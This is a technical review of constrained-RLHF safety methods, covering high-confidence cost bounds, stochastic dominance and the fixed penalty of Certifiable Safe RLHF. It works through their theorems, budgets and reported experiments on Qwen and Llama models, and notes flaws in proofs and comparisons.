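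Penalising the standard deviation also changes which responses training favours. Differentiating the constraint gives the penalty for one more point of cost on a single response, where μ is the average cost and S is the standard deviation:

λ · (1 + K · (c − μ) / S)

An extra point of cost adds a larger penalty when a response's cost is already above average. When the cost is more than S/K below average, the penalty for an extra point changes sign, so lowering the cost further makes the objective worse. This discourages the policy from offsetting harmful answers with extremely low costs on harmless ones.

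The final test uses a narrower margin. It adds about 1.28 standard errors to the average cost of the 4,000 held-out responses, a margin of 0.13 points if the standard deviation is 6.5. The training margin is much wider because training repeatedly checks the constraint on noisy batches, so some policies will appear to pass by chance.

The printed algorithm compares the upper bound on cost with zero, but the definition of safety compares expected cost with the budget, τ. The two comparisons agree only when τ is zero. If τ is −4, the algorithm must subtract τ from the bound before comparing it with zero. Otherwise it could accept a model with an average cost of −1, which exceeds the budget.

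The theorem guarantees that the method returns a model with an expected cost above the budget at most a fraction δ of the time. It assumes that the test average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 independent responses, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Setting δ to 0.1 doesn't guarantee that 90% of the models that pass are safe, because if a training procedure produced only over-budget models, every model that passed would be over budget. Retraining after each failure and reusing the same test prompts would weaken the guarantee.

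Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a budget of zero, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. No run returned an over-budget model. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But every model passed its final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

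They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five budgets:

| Budget | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High-confidence method met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pessimistic constraint probably helped at the two strictest budgets, although one run per budget is weak evidence. An ordinary Safe RLHF run with a somewhat lower cost target might also have met those budgets.

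GPT-4o-mini compared the two Llama models on 100 prompts. The high-confidence model won 55% and lost 30% of the comparisons on helpfulness, and won 46% and lost 29% on harmlessness. A stricter constraint alone shouldn't make a model more helpful. The high-confidence method also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, with two responses per prompt, which may account for some of the improvement.

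The most important limitation is that the guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. If the cost model gives dangerous advice a low score, the test will accept it with high confidence. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, so zero on its scale has no fixed meaning, yet they describe responses with positive costs as harmful.

Applying the final test to human labels would fix both problems. For a tolerated rate of 5% and a δ of 0.1, developers could label 400 held-out responses and accept the model only if at most 14 were unsafe. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass 9.9% of the time. A model with a rate of 2% would pass about 98% of the time, but a model at 4% would pass only about 36% of the time, even though it meets the standard. Labelling more responses would reduce these false rejections.

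### Comparing whole distributions

Another way to avoid the weaknesses of an average is to compare the full distribution of a policy's costs with a baseline's. The simplest condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, requires that for every cost level t, the share of responses with costs above t is no higher under the policy than under the baseline.

The earlier pair of policies illustrates the difference. Both average −3, but one has 20% of its responses at +10 and the other has none above −3. If the second policy is the baseline, the first fails because it has a larger share of responses above zero, however safe its other responses are.

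This condition depends only on the order of the costs. Doubling every cost, adding 3 to every cost, or stretching one part of the scale doesn't change the result, as long as higher costs stay higher. If developers pool the responses to all prompts, adding a different amount to each prompt's costs can still change the result by changing the order of responses to different prompts.

Developers then have to choose a baseline instead of a budget. If they use the starting model, the condition only prevents the policy from becoming worse, which is too weak when the starting model is unsafe. Requiring the share above every level to fall by half would be stronger, but someone would still have to choose that fraction. A trusted, already safe model would be a better baseline, if one exists and its behaviour suits the same prompts.

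Exact dominance is also difficult to establish from samples. Suppose two identical policies each have a 5% chance of producing a response above some level. In samples of 1,000 responses from each, the measured shares above that level typically differ by about one percentage point. A practical test has to add a tolerance or a confidence level to allow for such differences.

### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

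The policy in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* maximises:

E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

The weight λ is fixed, and d is the budget. The cost penalty is zero while the average cost is within budget and grows in proportion to any excess. The program also includes a KL penalty.

The fixed penalty has an advantage over a fixed weight on all cost. In the earlier example with three policies and a budget of 0, the best mixture has a reward of 6, and the right multiplier is 2. The table shows the objective under the new penalty.

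| Weight λ | Permissive | Selective | Refusing | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | −8 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 | −170 | −22 | 2 | 6 |

Under the new penalty, the selective policy scores highest at a weight of 1 but exceeds the budget. At any weight above 2, the mixture scores highest and meets the budget exactly, so in theory developers only need a weight that is large enough. With an ordinary fixed weight of 3 on all cost, the refusing policy would score highest.

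The paper's theorem gives a cruder rule. It assumes that rewards lie between −R and R, that at least one policy meets the budget d, and that training finds the best possible policy for the penalised objective. According to the theorem, if the multiplier λ is at least R/ε, that policy's average cost is at most d + ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within budget.

One step of the proof also needs the best policy within budget to have a non-negative reward, which the stated conditions don't ensure. With R = 10, ε = 1 and λ = 10, a policy that meets the budget exactly and has a reward of −10 scores −10. Another policy that has a reward of 10 but is 1.5 points over budget scores 10 − 15 = −5, so it is preferred even though its excess is larger than the 1 the theorem allows. Doubling the required weight to 2R/ε fixes the theorem.

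Even the original rule requires very large weights. The cost lies between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.01 would be a useful guarantee, but with R = 10 it requires a weight of 1,000. The experiments in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* use a weight of 20, which with the same R would guarantee only that the average cost is at most 0.5 above the budget. The paper acknowledges that it uses a moderate weight and doesn't use R to set it.

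Choosing too large a weight did harm in the paper's own experiment, although the theory suggests it would not. With weights from 3 to 10, many responses to attack prompts remained unsafe. With a weight of 30, all the plotted responses fell in the safe region, but many had low helpfulness scores. The researchers chose the weight by trying several values, and they write that "the choice of λ is task-dependent".

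Noise in the batch averages can explain part of this gap between theory and practice. The program switches the penalty on whenever a batch's average cost is over budget, which sometimes happens by chance even when the policy complies. If the penalty is on in a tenth of batches, a weight of 20 acts on average like a multiplier of about 2. So when the right multiplier is 2, training settles roughly where one batch in ten is over budget. The policy's true average cost is then about 1.3 standard errors below the budget, or about 1.5 with a weight of 30. A larger weight or a smaller batch therefore adds safety margin and reduces helpfulness.

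The fixed penalty doesn't build up with past violations, so it can't produce the slow cycles of an accumulating multiplier. Its weight on cost can still jump between 0 and 20 as the average cost crosses the budget.

The budget, d, is hard to interpret. The table of settings lists values of −0.4 and −0.5, but a cost between 0 and 1 cannot have a negative average. If the values are meant literally, the penalty would always be on, and the method would be the same as training with a fixed weight of 20 on all cost. If the minus sign comes from a different convention, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5, which on a calibrated scale would allow 40% or 50% of responses to be unsafe.

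In tests, the finished policy was much safer than that. The experiment that compared the two cost models under an adaptive multiplier also tested both with the fixed penalty.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
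| New | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty greatly improved safety with both cost models, and WildGuard, the independent classifier, rated the responses similarly. The policies with the fixed penalty were also more helpful, so the full method is probably a real improvement over the baseline on these prompts.

It's less clear that the improvement comes from fixing the penalty. The new cost model's scores span only one point, so a multiplier near 1, where Safe RLHF usually starts, can change the objective by at most about one point, while a weight of 20 can change it by many times more. If the adaptive runs kept the usual starting value and learning rate, their multiplier may have been too small for most of training. A fairer comparison would rescale those settings for the new cost model or start the adaptive multiplier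 at 20.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also applies the penalty to each candidate when choosing among several responses. It picks the one with the highest r − λ · max(c − d, 0), so a safe response can't make up for a harmful one. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for a Safe RLHF policy under the same procedure. Here, developers could drop the weight λ by discarding every candidate whose cost is above d and choosing the most helpful of the rest. They would still need to choose d and decide what to do when every candidate exceeds it.
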